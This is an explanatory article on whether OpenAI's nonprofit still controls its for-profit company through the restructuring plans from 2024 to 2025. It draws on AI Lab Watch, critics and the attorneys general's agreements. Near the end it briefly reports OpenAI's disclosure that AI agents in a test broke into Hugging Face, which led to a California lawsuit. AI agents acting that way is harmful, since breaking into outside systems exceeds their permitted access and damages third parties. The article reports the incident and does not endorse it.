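# AI Lab Watch on whether OpenAI's nonprofit still controls the company

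## AI Lab Watch and how OpenAI's nonprofit held control before 2025

OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, combines a charity and a business. Its founders set up the charity in 2015 as OpenAI, Inc., a research nonprofit funded by donations, and it was renamed the OpenAI Foundation in October 2025. The company that builds and sells the models was created later to raise far more money from investors than donors could give. The nonprofit's stated mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work) benefits all of humanity, while investors want a return. These aims are often compatible, but the legal structure matters when they conflict, because it affects whether the nonprofit can decide between safety and revenue.

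While OpenAI reworked its structure, Zach Stein-Perlman followed the question of whether its nonprofit still controlled the company. He launched the website AI Lab Watch on 30 April 2024 and built it mostly alone, though a friend did most of the web development. In *Introducing AI Lab Watch*, Stein-Perlman (2024) described the project as "unincorporated, unfunded" and unaffiliated with any organisation, and asked for help finding it an institutional home. The site had a blog, a scorecard that graded AI companies on safety, and a set of reference pages. He thought the best reference page was the one listing companies' safety commitments. That page was separate from the scorecard and did not affect the grades. He stopped maintaining the site in September 2025, a month before the recapitalization that gave OpenAI its present form, in which investors exchanged their capped profit rights for ordinary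 shares.

Corporate control counted toward a company's grade in 2024 but no longer did by 2025. The first scorecard had a category called "internal governance", which a commenter posting as Dan H criticized under the AI Lab Watch announcement on the forum LessWrong. He wrote that the category seemed to depend on whether a company was a nonprofit or a public benefit corporation (a for-profit company with a stated public purpose). By his reading, whistleblower policies earned 30% of the points and avoiding non-disparagement agreements another 20%, while a chief risk officer or an internal audit committee earned nothing. He also thought it underrated old, large firms such as Microsoft and Google, where established processes make it harder for one leader to act alone. Stein-Perlman called the feedback very helpful and mentioned some factual disagreements without specifying them. The criticism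 has some force, since giving points for legal form rewards a company for having a structure, whether or not that structure would work under pressure.

A year later, Stein-Perlman (2025) wrote in *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety* that he had redone the scorecard's content from scratch. He saw it mostly as a collection of information because he did not "feel great about the numbers". The AI Lab Watch (2025) scorecard had seven categories that July: risk assessment (27% of the weight), scheming risk prevention (21%), boosting safety research (14%), misuse prevention (12%), preparation for extreme security (12%), sharing information on risks (8%) and planning (6%). None of them covers who controls the company, so OpenAI's scores don't measure its nonprofit's control. Stein-Perlman's views on control are in his posts instead.

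### How Stein-Perlman judged a corporate structure

The day after the launch, he published *Questions for labs*, a list of questions he had sent to the companies a week earlier. He asked OpenAI what it planned to do about the limit on investors' profits, and for details of some governance guidelines it had announced without explaining. He asked Google DeepMind, more bluntly, whether his impression was correct that Google could ultimately do whatever it wanted with DeepMind and that DeepMind's leaders had "no hard power". He got almost no replies, though he had allowed only a week and wrote that he was not trying to shame anyone.

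Hard power here means the legal ability to act against investors' wishes. He looked for it most closely at Anthropic, OpenAI's rival and the maker of Claude. Anthropic had created a Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees with no financial stake in the company. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, who had served as Anthropic's outside counsel, wrote in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) that the Trust would gain over time the power to elect a majority of the company's board.

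In AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic’s Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, posted on 27 May 2024, Stein-Perlman asked who could overrule the Trust. Anthropic had disclosed that a large enough supermajority of stockholders could change the Trust and its powers without the trustees' consent, but it gave no percentages. He argued that nobody outside could assess this "failsafe" without the thresholds, and that a few large investors, perhaps Amazon and Google, might easily meet them. It later became public that neither held voting shares. He added that stockholders might never need to use the power, because trustees who know it exists may avoid crossing them. He didn't claim that the Trust should have as much power as possible, and he accepted that some other group might reasonably hold a check on it, but he objected to the secrecy.

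He then ordered Anthropic's certificate of incorporation from the State of Delaware. This is the founding document that a company files with the state, and it sets out share classes, voting rights and purpose. Stein-Perlman (2024), in *Anthropic’s Certificate of Incorporation*, reported the missing numbers. Until November 2025, stockholders could rewrite the Trust's powers by either of two routes:

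- 75% of all voting power, leaving out the Trust's own shares, or
- a simple majority in each of three groups: the founders' voting shares, the Series A preferred shares (from an early funding round), and the other voting preferred shares.

After that date the first route required 85%. The second required 75% of the founders' shares, half of the Series A and 75% of the other preferred. Both routes also needed the consent of at least three quarters of the board, which means four votes on a board of five. Once the Trust had chosen three directors, no such amendment could pass without the consent of at least two of them.

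This was better protection than he had feared, and he called the absence of anything bad a small positive update. But he expected most of the stockholders' leverage to lie beyond the certificate, in the Trust Agreement, the contract that governs the trustees, which Anthropic had not published. He was particularly bothered by a provision, described by Anthropic's lawyers, that let the company and stockholders with large, long-standing holdings enforce the agreement. In a later comment he relayed an outside opinion that such a clause is normal in Delaware and matters only if the trustees break the rules. By then he also tentatively thought the voting thresholds "super reasonable". The *Harvard Law Review* chapter *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* finds a different weakness in the same clause. Stockholders might well sue trustees who harm the company, but presumably not lax trustees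 who let it pursue an unsafe and profitable strategy.

Stein-Perlman wrote that he lacked the background to test the certificate properly and would probably miss a well-hidden loophole, so he wanted an expert in corporate law to read it too. Still, few others had obtained the documents at all. When Willison (2026) wanted to trace how Anthropic's stated purpose had changed over the years, he found the material in Stein-Perlman's shared folder.

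He did not do the same for OpenAI in 2024, and gave his reasons in a footnote: he had specific questions about the Trust but no comparable ones about other companies, Vox had already published a comparable OpenAI document, and OpenAI was "more complicated".

### The structure OpenAI built in 2019

OpenAI's structure before 2025 was complicated, but his two questions, who appoints the directors and who can overrule whoever appoints them, have fairly clear answers.

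The nonprofit's board elected its own members. There were no shareholders to vote on directors, because the nonprofit's 2015 certificate ruled out any capital stock. The bylaws, which OpenAI filed with California's attorney general in 2017 along with its *Initial Registration Form*, gave the sitting directors the exclusive right to elect and remove directors and to set their number, from one to seven. The three directors at that time were Christopher Clark, Elon Musk and Sam Altman. Investors could not vote the board out. Its members also owed investors nothing as directors, because a charity's directors owe their duties to its purposes. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* explains that typically only a fellow director or the state attorney general can sue to enforce those duties.

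In 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit company under the nonprofit. It began as a limited partnership and later became a limited liability company, a form in which the founding contract can loosen or remove managers' usual duties to investors. The nonprofit kept management control. The partnership agreement required the business to put the nonprofit's charitable purposes ahead of profits for the other participants, and OpenAI advised investors to view their investment "in the spirit of a donation". OpenAI also promised to withhold licences for any artificial general intelligence from investors and keep them for the benefit of the nonprofit and the rest of humanity.

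OpenAI also had a profit cap, which limited investors' earnings to at most 100 times their investment. Anything above the cap would go to the nonprofit. At a cap of 100 times, if a $1 million investment produced $150 million, the investor would keep $100 million and the nonprofit would receive the other $50 million.

The cap on investors' returns was a simple rule for dividing profits and potentially worth a great deal to the nonprofit, but it was a weak way to make investors care less about profit. An investor weighing a tenfold return against a twentyfold one, both below the cap, had the same reason to push for the larger as a shareholder anywhere else. Weiss (2026), in *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups*, adds that the most important investors in AI startups are often big technology firms that want early access to the technology or new markets for their own products. A cap on returns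 does not affect those motives, and investors can also profit from commercial deals with the startup that the cap does not cover. Weiss also suggests that the cap could backfire, because people with little to gain from future growth may resist giving up value today for the sake of that growth, and stricter safety standards can require them to do so.

The nonprofit's control therefore depended on its board. On paper, the board's position was about as strong as the law could make it. It chose its own members, ran the business, and had a duty to the mission. If the directors thought a product was unsafe, they could stop it without having to answer to investors.

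### November 2023

In November 2023 the board used its power to remove Sam Altman as chief executive. Microsoft, venture capitalists and OpenAI's own staff then mounted a pressure campaign, according to TIME. Five days after his removal, Altman had the job back, and most of the directors who had fired him were leaving.

The board backed down without being overruled. Employees had threatened to leave en masse for Microsoft, which would have left the directors in control of a company with almost no staff. Weiss treats this as a general weakness of such structures. Board seats and vetoes provide only part of the control over a company, because whoever supplies its money, computing power or expertise also has some. Even directors who care only about the public interest may give way if the company would otherwise fail. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* more specifically blames "superstakeholders",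 suppliers and employees who also hold a large stake in future profits. OpenAI had protected its mission from ordinary shareholders but then gave equity to employees it could not do without.

One defeat can't settle how much power the board had. In the comments under Stein-Perlman's first post on the Trust, one reader objected to the word "powerless", arguing that a board whose powers meet legal and political limits still has powers. The reader added that the firing might have stuck under slightly different circumstances, since in the days afterwards traders on prediction markets put the chance of Altman's quick return well below 90%, and for long stretches below 50%. Another reader replied that the odds reflected only what traders knew, and that the board might have been bound to lose for reasons they could not see, such as the strength of Microsoft's position. The directors had also picked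 about the hardest fight open to them, over a chief executive whom the staff wanted to keep. A decision to hold back one model would probably have given employees much less reason to walk out. Still, after November 2023 the bylaws alone were no longer enough to show that the nonprofit controlled the company.

### What a public benefit corporation is

OpenAI's later plans all involve making the company a public benefit corporation (PBC), the legal form Anthropic already used. A PBC is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests with a stated public benefit. In Delaware, where both companies are registered, directors must also weigh the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct. The certificate of incorporation names the public benefit, which for Anthropic is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly "for the long term benefit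 of humanity".

Delaware courts generally do not second-guess how a PBC's directors balance profit and purpose, provided the directors act with care and without a conflict of interest, and members of the public who disagree have no right to sue. This differs only slightly from an ordinary corporation, because, as Weiss points out, ordinary directors already have wide freedom to spend on safety if they can plausibly connect it to long-term value. But it protects the mission less than OpenAI's old governing documents did, which put the mission ahead of any obligation to make a profit. According to Tech Policy Press' *OpenAI Must Remain Accountable to the Public and Its Charitable Purpose*, a PBC's board may lawfully choose profit over purpose, even if a nonprofit appointed its directors. The plan OpenAI announced in late 2024 would have made the company a PBC and also ended the nonprofit's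 control.

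## The three restructuring plans and what AI Lab Watch said of them

Between December 2024 and October 2025, OpenAI went through three versions of its restructuring. All three turned the company into a public benefit corporation, but they differed on whether the nonprofit would still control it and on what the nonprofit would get in exchange for its old rights.

Stein-Perlman wrote far less about OpenAI's restructuring than about Anthropic's Trust. None of the short notes, or "quick takes", from LessWrong that he collected in *Zach Stein-Perlman's Shortform* is devoted to any of the three plans, and the last five issues of AI Lab Watch's newsletter, from July to September 2025, are on other subjects. He did make a few remarks on two matters that affect all three plans: whether the nonprofit's board would stand up to Sam Altman, and what the profit caps really were.

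### December 2024: a company that runs itself

On 27 December 2024 OpenAI proposed a public benefit corporation (PBC) that would run the business independently of the nonprofit. The nonprofit would have received shares in the PBC, hired its own staff, and spent its wealth on charitable work in fields such as health care, education and science. It would have become one of the richest charities in the world but lost its authority over how OpenAI develops AI. According to Axios' *Where OpenAI's for-profit switcheroo leaves Sam Altman* (2025), a big part of Altman's plan was to make the business independent of the nonprofit board, which had fired him in 2023.

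Investors in OpenAI's autumn 2024 funding round required the company to restructure within two years, and investors in a later round led by the Japanese investment group SoftBank required it to do so by the end of 2025. Tens of billions of dollars depended on OpenAI meeting those terms.

The best-organised opposition came in April 2025, in an open letter to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise the nonprofit. The letter and the group behind it share the name Not For Private Gain, and the group included legal and AI experts, people from other nonprofits and former OpenAI employees. Not For Private Gain (2025) argues that OpenAI's mission is about who benefits from the technology, which is a different goal from building it. On this reading, OpenAI has to show that giving up control would make a good outcome for humanity more likely, not just that the new structure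 would help it raise money and build faster. The letter's concern is that without control, a charity that funds hospitals and schools can't do much about an unsafe model.

Stein-Perlman's most relevant remark probably dates from around this time. It appears in a quick take he posted from notes he had written for an acquaintance on what AI companies should do and what they were doing. The take was public by June 2025 and links to a list of companies' safety papers covering 2023 and 2024. On internal governance, he advised readers to assume that every company does whatever its leadership wants. He wrote that OpenAI's nonprofit was "probably controlled by Sam Altman and will probably lose control soon". He thought Anthropic's Trust might possibly matter, but it didn't seem to be working well.

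He gave no reasons there, but he had given some in mid-2024, in reply to a summary of OpenAI's safety work that mentioned a new Safety and Security Committee. Stein-Perlman wrote that he had "epsilon confidence" in the board, meaning practically none. He doubted that it could oversee safety, because it had no AI safety experts except on security. He also doubted that it would use much power when it should, "given the history of the board and Altman". OpenAI later addressed the first complaint in part by appointing Zico Kolter, a machine learning professor whose work it described as mostly about safety and robustness. Stein-Perlman noted the appointment in another quick take. It does little to settle whether the board would be willing to use its power.

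Stein-Perlman's two claims about the nonprofit are in tension. If Altman already controlled its board, taking away the board's legal authority would change less in practice than the plan's opponents feared. He did not draw that conclusion, and it would be hasty, because future directors could use a right that today's directors never would, and an attorney general could press the board to use it. The evidence that Altman controlled the board is also indirect. Axios noted that the board's membership had almost entirely changed since the firing, which one would expect if Altman had picked a friendly board, but also after any failed attempt to remove a chief executive.

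### May 2025: the nonprofit keeps control

On 5 May 2025 OpenAI dropped its plan to make the company independent of the nonprofit. Fortune (2025) called this more than an about-face, since OpenAI had been working on the restructuring for over a year. Regulators, AI safety advocates and competitors had objected to the split, and Elon Musk had sued.

Under the revised plan, the company would still become a PBC, but the nonprofit would control it and also be a large shareholder. OpenAI said that the nonprofit already oversaw and controlled the business and would continue to do so, and that the PBC would have the same mission as the nonprofit. It did not announce how large the nonprofit's stake would be.

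The May plan would still remove the profit caps, and PBC status doesn't limit what a shareholder can earn. Axios noted that this would let OpenAI keep the funding that depended on a restructuring, provided it met the deadlines. The May plan reversed the December plan on control but gave investors the financial change they had asked for.

Stein-Perlman published no quick take on the announcement. The announcement contradicted one part of his earlier forecast, because the nonprofit was no longer set to lose legal control. It did not affect his other claim, that Altman controlled the nonprofit, because the plan left the same people on its board.

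He had also asked AI companies in general, in a list of "not-super-ambitious asks", to explain publicly the processes and governance structures that determine their deployment decisions, and ideally to make those structures good. OpenAI's May statement named the body that would be in control but did not explain how that body would take part in a decision to release a model. Most of the argument over the following weeks was about that omission.

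### How others read the May announcement

The most detailed criticism came from the journalist Garrison Lovely, whose *What OpenAI told California's attorney general* (2025) reported on a letter OpenAI sent to the attorney general on 15 May. Lovely pointed out that the existing company's operating agreement legally bound its management to put the mission first, while a PBC's directors would only have to balance the mission against shareholders' interests.

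Suppose the company has a profitable model ready and its safety staff ask for three more months of testing. Under the old agreement, managers who believed the mission required the delay had to accept it, whatever it cost. Directors of a PBC would have to weigh the delay against the lost revenue, and could lawfully decide either way. The nonprofit could dismiss them if it objected, but Lovely argues that the power to fire directors doesn't change their legal duties in office, so their replacements would also have to balance the two. On this reading, the nonprofit goes from managing the business directly to being a shareholder that hires and fires the people who manage it.

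Lovely suggested that this was one likely reason investors who had demanded the right to claw back their money were reportedly more comfortable with the new plan. That may be so, but the investors were also getting uncapped returns, which could explain their consent even if directors' duties had not changed.

In *OpenAI Claims Nonprofit Will Retain Nominal Control* (2025), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued that the nonprofit would keep control in name only. He thought it needs control so that it can affect key decisions as they are being made, and that a right to replace directors works too slowly for that. In the example above, the nonprofit would have to learn of the dispute, decide to act, and find new directors, and by then the model might already be released. Mowshowitz also worried that any stronger power the nonprofit kept would come under pressure, because such a power isn't standard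 in a company. He expected commercial interests to keep pushing for more control and more of the profits, citing necessity each time. "You're playing defense, forever", he wrote. He thought every compromise strengthened those interests, and that this one would leave them better off than if the structure were left alone.

Tyler Whitmer, a litigator who co-wrote another letter to regulators, made the strongest criticism. The summary of his interview in 80,000 Hours' *Don't believe OpenAI's "nonprofit" spin* calls the promise to retain control "in itself largely meaningless". Whitmer argues that OpenAI planned to convert to a PBC both before and after the announcement, and that the conversion alone would dramatically weaken the nonprofit's ability to direct the business toward its mission.

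Rose Chan Loui, who directs a centre on philanthropy and nonprofits at UCLA's law school, cautiously welcomed the news in 80,000 Hours' *Did OpenAI give up, or is this just a new trap?*, recorded on 6 May with the host Rob Wiblin. The December plan had alarmed Wiblin because it would have left the attorneys general with no say over what the company did. Now they had leverage again, and the two discussed how to use it. The attorneys general could make sure that the contracts giving the nonprofit its control were watertight and did not accidentally shut them out. They could also insist that most board members be truly independent, with a ban on both direct and indirect ties.

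Whitmer's conclusion goes too far in one respect. A shareholder that can replace every director has much more influence than one that cannot, because directors who know they can lose their seats have a reason to listen before a dispute leads to their removal. Under the December plan, the nonprofit would not have had that right. But Whitmer and Lovely were right that the promise of control left the directors' duties unsettled. Chan Loui's approach was in effect a way to settle them, since the attorneys general had not yet agreed to anything.

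Stein-Perlman's text overlaps with these readings on one point, Altman's control of the nonprofit's board. Stein-Perlman had already thought such control probable, and Mowshowitz also raised the question of its extent. If they are right, better contracts would be of limited help, because the people holding the rights might not want to use them. Stein-Perlman's quick takes don't discuss the change in directors' duties, which is central to Lovely's and Whitmer's case.

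### October 2025: the recapitalization

According to *The OpenAI governance transition*, OpenAI announced the final version on 28 October 2025. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the company, a stake OpenAI valued at roughly $130 billion. Microsoft, which had the power to block the deal, received about 27%, or $135 billion, along with changes to its partnership terms. Both figures imply a total value of about $500 billion. Employees and other investors hold the remaining 47%.

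The nonprofit's control comes from a special class of shares that lets it appoint and remove the directors. That power doesn't depend on its 26% stake, which would not normally be enough to control a company.

The nonprofit also holds a warrant, a right to receive more shares if the company's valuation reaches a certain milestone. OpenAI cited the warrant when it said the nonprofit was positioned to be the largest long-term beneficiary of the company's success. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* pointed out that OpenAI had not published how many shares the warrant provides, so outsiders cannot check that description.

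OpenAI's case for the deal was mainly about money. At an event for its online forum that week, its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said the restructuring removed the biggest bottleneck in advancing AI, which was access to computing power and infrastructure. The restructuring also cleared the way for a stock market listing. Obsolete, Lovely's newsletter, put OpenAI's projected cash burn at $115 billion through 2029.

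Stein-Perlman continued to post on LessWrong into 2026, including about OpenAI, but none of his quick takes discusses the recapitalization.

### What the nonprofit gave up with the profit caps

One of Stein-Perlman's older quick takes helps with the hardest financial question about the deal. He wrote it because he and his friends had misunderstood the profit cap, and he assumed others had too. The familiar 100x cap applied to OpenAI's first investment round. For later rounds OpenAI negotiated a cap with each investor, and in 2021 Altman said it was in the "single digits now", which Stein-Perlman took to refer to new investments. He also relayed 2023 reports that the cap would rise by 20% a year from 2025, which OpenAI had neither discussed nor acknowledged. He was unsure how employees' equity worked. He concluded that OpenAI was better described as a company that tends to negotiate profit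 caps than as a "capped-profit company".

The reported 20% increase greatly changes what the caps were worth. Suppose the caps together let investors and employees take $1 trillion, with everything above that going to the nonprofit, and the company eventually produced $5 trillion for its owners. The table compares the old terms with a plain 26% stake. The amounts are invented and leave out the warrant and any later sale of new shares, which would shrink the 26%.

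| Terms | Nonprofit's share of $5 trillion |
|---|---|
| Caps fixed at $1 trillion in total | $4 trillion |
| Caps growing 20% a year for ten years, to about $6.2 trillion | Nothing |
| 26% stake | $1.3 trillion |

The stake also pays out at any level of success, and it is worth more than the old claim if the company does only moderately well. With caps fixed at $1 trillion, the old terms would have given the nonprofit more than 26% only if the total exceeded about $1.35 trillion. Exchanging the old claim for the stake could be reasonable for a charity that wants money to spend. It is a worse trade if the cap was meant to ensure that the gains from a technology that transforms the economy go to everyone.

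Critics mostly had extreme success in mind. Obsolete wrote that the caps might ultimately have delivered trillions to the nonprofit, which is possible, but only if OpenAI succeeded enormously and the caps did not grow too fast. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, argued that no other transfer of value away from a charity came close, whether or not one accepts the word "theft". He granted that the nonprofit's performance looks better if one counts from its founding. He also quoted Aidan McLaughlin, an OpenAI employee, who replied to critics that the company now had the same structure as Patagonia and Anthropic, and that the nonprofit's stake was worth only slightly less than all of Anthropic. Both sides can be right about the numbers, because a stake can be among the largest any charity has held and still be worth less than the rights given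 up for it.

### How critics judged the final terms on control

Several of the same critics were less negative about control than about money. Obsolete reported that the deal had at first seemed a total defeat for opponents of the restructuring, but that the details included "modest but meaningful" protections, some written into the new company's founding document. Mowshowitz still considered the nonprofit's control weaker than before.

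In its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), Not For Private Gain, the group behind the April letter, called the outcome "inherently contrary" to OpenAI's charitable mission but a substantial improvement on the original proposal. The two attorneys general had obtained 20 concessions before agreeing not to object. The group most valued the one requiring the company's directors to put the mission ahead of shareholders' interests on safety and security. This only partly answers the objection that Lovely and Whitmer had raised in May, because directors may still balance the mission against shareholders' interests in all other decisions.

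## Power over the board: who appoints directors, what they owe and who can enforce it

Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the state's agreement with the nonprofit, the nonprofit's board has the sole power to appoint the company's directors and can also remove them. These powers come from special shares, called Class N, and last as long as the nonprofit keeps them.

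### Who can remove directors or change the rules

Only the nonprofit can appoint directors, but it shares the power to remove them. OpenAI's *Our structure* correctly states that the nonprofit can replace directors at any time, but *Not For Private Gain*, citing the company's certificate of incorporation, reports that shareholders can also dismiss them by a two-thirds vote. Shareholders other than the nonprofit can remove at most a third of the board in any twelve months.

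Shareholders would find it hard to remove directors against the nonprofit's wishes. If each share carries one vote and holdings are as they were in October 2025, the nonprofit has 26% of the votes. If it voted against a removal, about 90% of the other shares would have to be voted in favour to reach the required two-thirds (66.7 out of 74). If Microsoft also voted against, the removal would fail even if everyone else agreed. But the nonprofit could not block a removal by itself, because that takes more than a third of the votes, and its percentage will shrink if the company issues new stock to others.

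If investors voted to remove a director, the nonprofit would choose the replacement. Not For Private Gain argues that this power to remove directors still weakens the nonprofit's control, since investors could use it against directors who seem too focused on the mission.

Changing the rules is harder. At Anthropic, when Stein-Perlman asked who could overrule whom, a large enough majority of stockholders could rewrite the Trust's powers without the trustees. OpenAI's investors can't do that to the nonprofit. While it holds the Class N shares, the company needs its written approval to:

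- amend the company's corporate governance guidelines
- change the part of the certificate that states the mission
- sell the company or its material assets
- issue more Class N shares
- create other shares that vote on the election of directors, with an exception for some Class B common stock, such as shares issued for an acquisition
- change the certificate or bylaws in a way that disproportionately harms the holder of the Class N shares.

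The nonprofit's board could still give the power away, because the agreement lets it decide whether to relinquish the Class N shares, and the approval rights last only while the nonprofit holds those shares. The nonprofit would have to notify California's attorney general at least 21 days before consenting to a change of control, and its directors would have to defend the choice as good for the mission. The notice requirement doesn't let the attorney general block the change, so an attorney general who objected would have to go to court.

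A stock market listing could threaten these rights. In a September review of how OpenAI had kept its promises, Not For Private Gain (2026) cited reports of a listing in 2027 or sooner. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*, reported that OpenAI named David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY to its boards in July. Selling ordinary shares to the public need not affect the Class N shares, but Not For Private Gain wants OpenAI to confirm that the nonprofit's powers will survive. It also wants the nonprofit to publish any approval it gives as part of the listing. Aguilar and Bracy (2026), in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI’s corporate switch from nonprofit status*, argue that the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US stock offerings, should now get involved too.

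### What the 26% stake measures

The nonprofit owns 26% of the company, which determines how much it would receive from a dividend or a sale. Its right to appoint directors would be the same if it owned 5% or 50%.

The nonprofit's share of the equity doesn't measure its control. Under the old structure, it managed the whole business, though Not For Private Gain cites 2023 reporting that it then had about 2% of the equity, in addition to its claim on profits above the caps. Its equity share grew thirteenfold in October 2025 without a matching increase in control.

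The nonprofit's control shrank for the reason Lovely had given in May 2025. It went from managing the business to choosing the people who manage it, a change that can't be expressed as a percentage. Its board could once make the company's decisions itself, through OpenAI GP LLC, an intermediary the nonprofit owned. Not For Private Gain (2025), a letter sent to the attorneys general in May 2025, quoted the Delaware Supreme Court's description of shareholders' control as often "latent and indirect in form".

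The size of the stake affects how many votes the nonprofit has against a removal, and it may affect how the nonprofit uses its control. The nonprofit's warrant pays out only if the company's share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that this rewards speed when caution would serve the public better.

### What the directors owe

The company's directors may still balance the mission against shareholders' returns on most matters, but on safety and security issues they "may not consider the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest" besides the mission.

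In the earlier example, safety staff want three more months to test a profitable model. Directors can no longer count shareholders' lost profit as a reason to refuse, but they could still refuse if they sincerely believed that an early release would do more good, or that OpenAI needed the revenue to stay ahead of less careful rivals. Their duty doesn't require them to choose the most cautious option, and an outsider would find it hard to prove their real reason.

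The wording of the mission matters because the duty refers to it. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review published a year after the deal, faults OpenAI for dropping explicit references to safety from its mission statement during the restructuring. The mission that counts under the California Attorney General's agreement is the one in the nonprofit's certificate, and the company's mission must be identical to it. A director could still argue that an AGI that harmed people would not benefit all of humanity, but an explicit reference to safety would make that argument easier.

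The agreements apply the duty to safety and security issues "related to the OpenAI enterprise". They don't list these issues, but they expressly include everything that members of the Safety and Security Committee do in that role and the company board's decisions on the same matters. The committee oversees safety and security practices in developing and deploying models, so the duty seems to cover testing a model, protecting it from theft and deciding whether to release it. OpenAI has not published its own interpretation. Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI could easily clarify the committee's powers by disclosing the contract that gives the committee its right of approval.

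Several important decisions probably fall outside the duty, or at least near its edge:

- **Lobbying.** Not For Private Gain regrets that the duty does not explicitly cover it. A campaign against a safety law could affect risk more than the handling of a single model, and directors might treat it as ordinary business.
- **Selling artificial general intelligence.** OpenAI's old promise to withhold this technology from investors is gone, so the nonprofit must now rely on its general powers over directors and safety.
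- **Helping a rival.** OpenAI's Charter, a statement of its principles, contains a promise to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI first, and to assist it instead. The company must publish the Charter as the principles it will follow. But the promise is not in the certificate, which Not For Private Gain says it would have to be to bind the company legally.

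The duty applies only to directors, but employees make most of the daily decisions about safety. In May 2025, Not For Private Gain asked for a certificate that would require officers as well as directors to put the mission first, but the provision the attorneys general obtained names only the board. A director who learns of a dangerous test has to judge it by the mission, but the duty alone does not ensure that anyone tells the director about it.

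### Who can enforce the duties

Delaware's law on public benefit corporations leaves enforcement to shareholders. Not For Private Gain's May letter called the public benefit obligation "toothless in practice" because only significant shareholders can enforce it and none had ever done so in a reported case. Most investors have little reason to sue, since winning might mean the company gives up profits they would otherwise have shared in.

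The nonprofit is the exception because it is a large shareholder with a duty to the mission. It could sue the company's directors or replace them. But these rights are of little use if its own board doesn't want a confrontation, and no other shareholder has the same reason to act.

The attorneys general's agreements offer another route to enforcement, because they bind the nonprofit directly. Critics usually count 20 conditions, although California's agreement lists 21. That agreement is between the nonprofit and California's attorney general, so many of the company's obligations are promises the nonprofit made about a business it controls. Neither side can end the agreement without the other's consent, and disputes go to the Superior Court in San Francisco.

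The agreement also requires members of the nonprofit's Mission & Strategy Committee to be available to meet the California Attorney General's office twice a year, and senior people from the company to be available every quarter. The 21-day notice rule covers changes of control, changes to the company's mission, material cuts to the Class N rights and moving either headquarters out of California. A notice that leaves out material facts does not count as filed. The attorney general may hire experts to review these transactions, and the nonprofit has to pay for them.

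If OpenAI breaks a condition, the attorney general can ask the court to enforce it. The agreement sets no fine and does not automatically undo the recapitalization. The attorneys general also keep their usual power over charities. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), Delaware's attorney general legally represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are all of humanity. Not For Private Gain argues that the attorneys general could, in principle, act against the nonprofit's directors for keeping company directors who undermine the mission. They would not need a willing shareholder, but they would have to show that the nonprofit's directors had breached their duties, which is harder than showing that they had made a poor decision.

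Not For Private Gain expects this oversight to be narrower than before 2025 but perhaps more active. The attorneys general could previously examine everything the nonprofit did as manager of the business, but they had no schedule for it. Now they have specific promises to check and regular meetings where they can ask about them. As of September 2026, Not For Private Gain could find nothing public about how often the meetings took place or what they covered.

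California's best-known action against OpenAI relies on laws that apply to any business. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that AI agents in one of its tests had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In November the state sued, accusing OpenAI of deceptive safety claims and of developing models that could endanger the public, as Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) reported. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names both the nonprofit and the company as defendants and cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. The suit shows that the attorney general is willing to take OpenAI to court, but a state could bring a similar case against an AI company that had never had a nonprofit.

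### Musk's lawsuit

Elon Musk's lawsuit against the restructuring, *Musk v. Altman*, was at trial in May 2026, and the evidence gave critics new reasons to question the deal. Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026) announced that a coalition of more than 50 labour, philanthropic and civic organisations had asked California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to revisit the deal.

The agreement leaves Bonta some room to do so. He promised not to object only if OpenAI had left no material facts out of the information it gave him, so to object he would have to identify one that it withheld. He also reserved all his rights. The nonprofit kept its formal powers after the trial. In its September review, Not For Private Gain recorded that the nonprofit still held the Class N shares and could still appoint and remove directors.

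### The same people on both boards

The nonprofit's board can dismiss the company's directors, but most of its members are also company directors. When the recapitalization closed, the only nonprofit board member not on the company's board was Zico Kolter, the chair of the Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI said this overlap would keep the mission and commercial success advancing together and avoid "fragmented governance".

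Not For Private Gain replies that if these directors are loyal mainly to the company, the nonprofit's power to hire and fire them is "effectively meaningless". In that case, the Class N shares would mostly protect the sitting directors from large shareholders such as Microsoft. The group notes that in February 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI was considering special voting rights for the nonprofit, and that one possible reason was to prevent a hostile takeover by Musk.

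The overlap between the boards causes less legal conflict on safety than on other issues, because a director voting on a safety issue must consider only the mission on either board. On other issues, the duties of the two roles can conflict. Suppose a buyer offers a very high price for a major part of the company but would use the technology in ways that conflict with the mission. A company director may consider the benefit of that price to shareholders, but when the same person votes on whether the nonprofit should approve the sale, the mission has to come first. The attorneys general required directors with both roles to take annual training on these duties from the company's own chief compliance officer and outside lawyers. Training may help directors remember which role they are in, but it can't make them willing to vote against a decision they have just made in the other role.

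Testimony from the Musk trial adds to the doubt. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization" and described the company as the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". Not For Private Gain took this as a sign that OpenAI's leaders don't see oversight as the nonprofit's job. Taylor was answering a question about whether the nonprofit employed safety researchers, which makes the remark weaker evidence. But it still fits poorly with an agreement that makes the nonprofit responsible for overseeing safety across the company.

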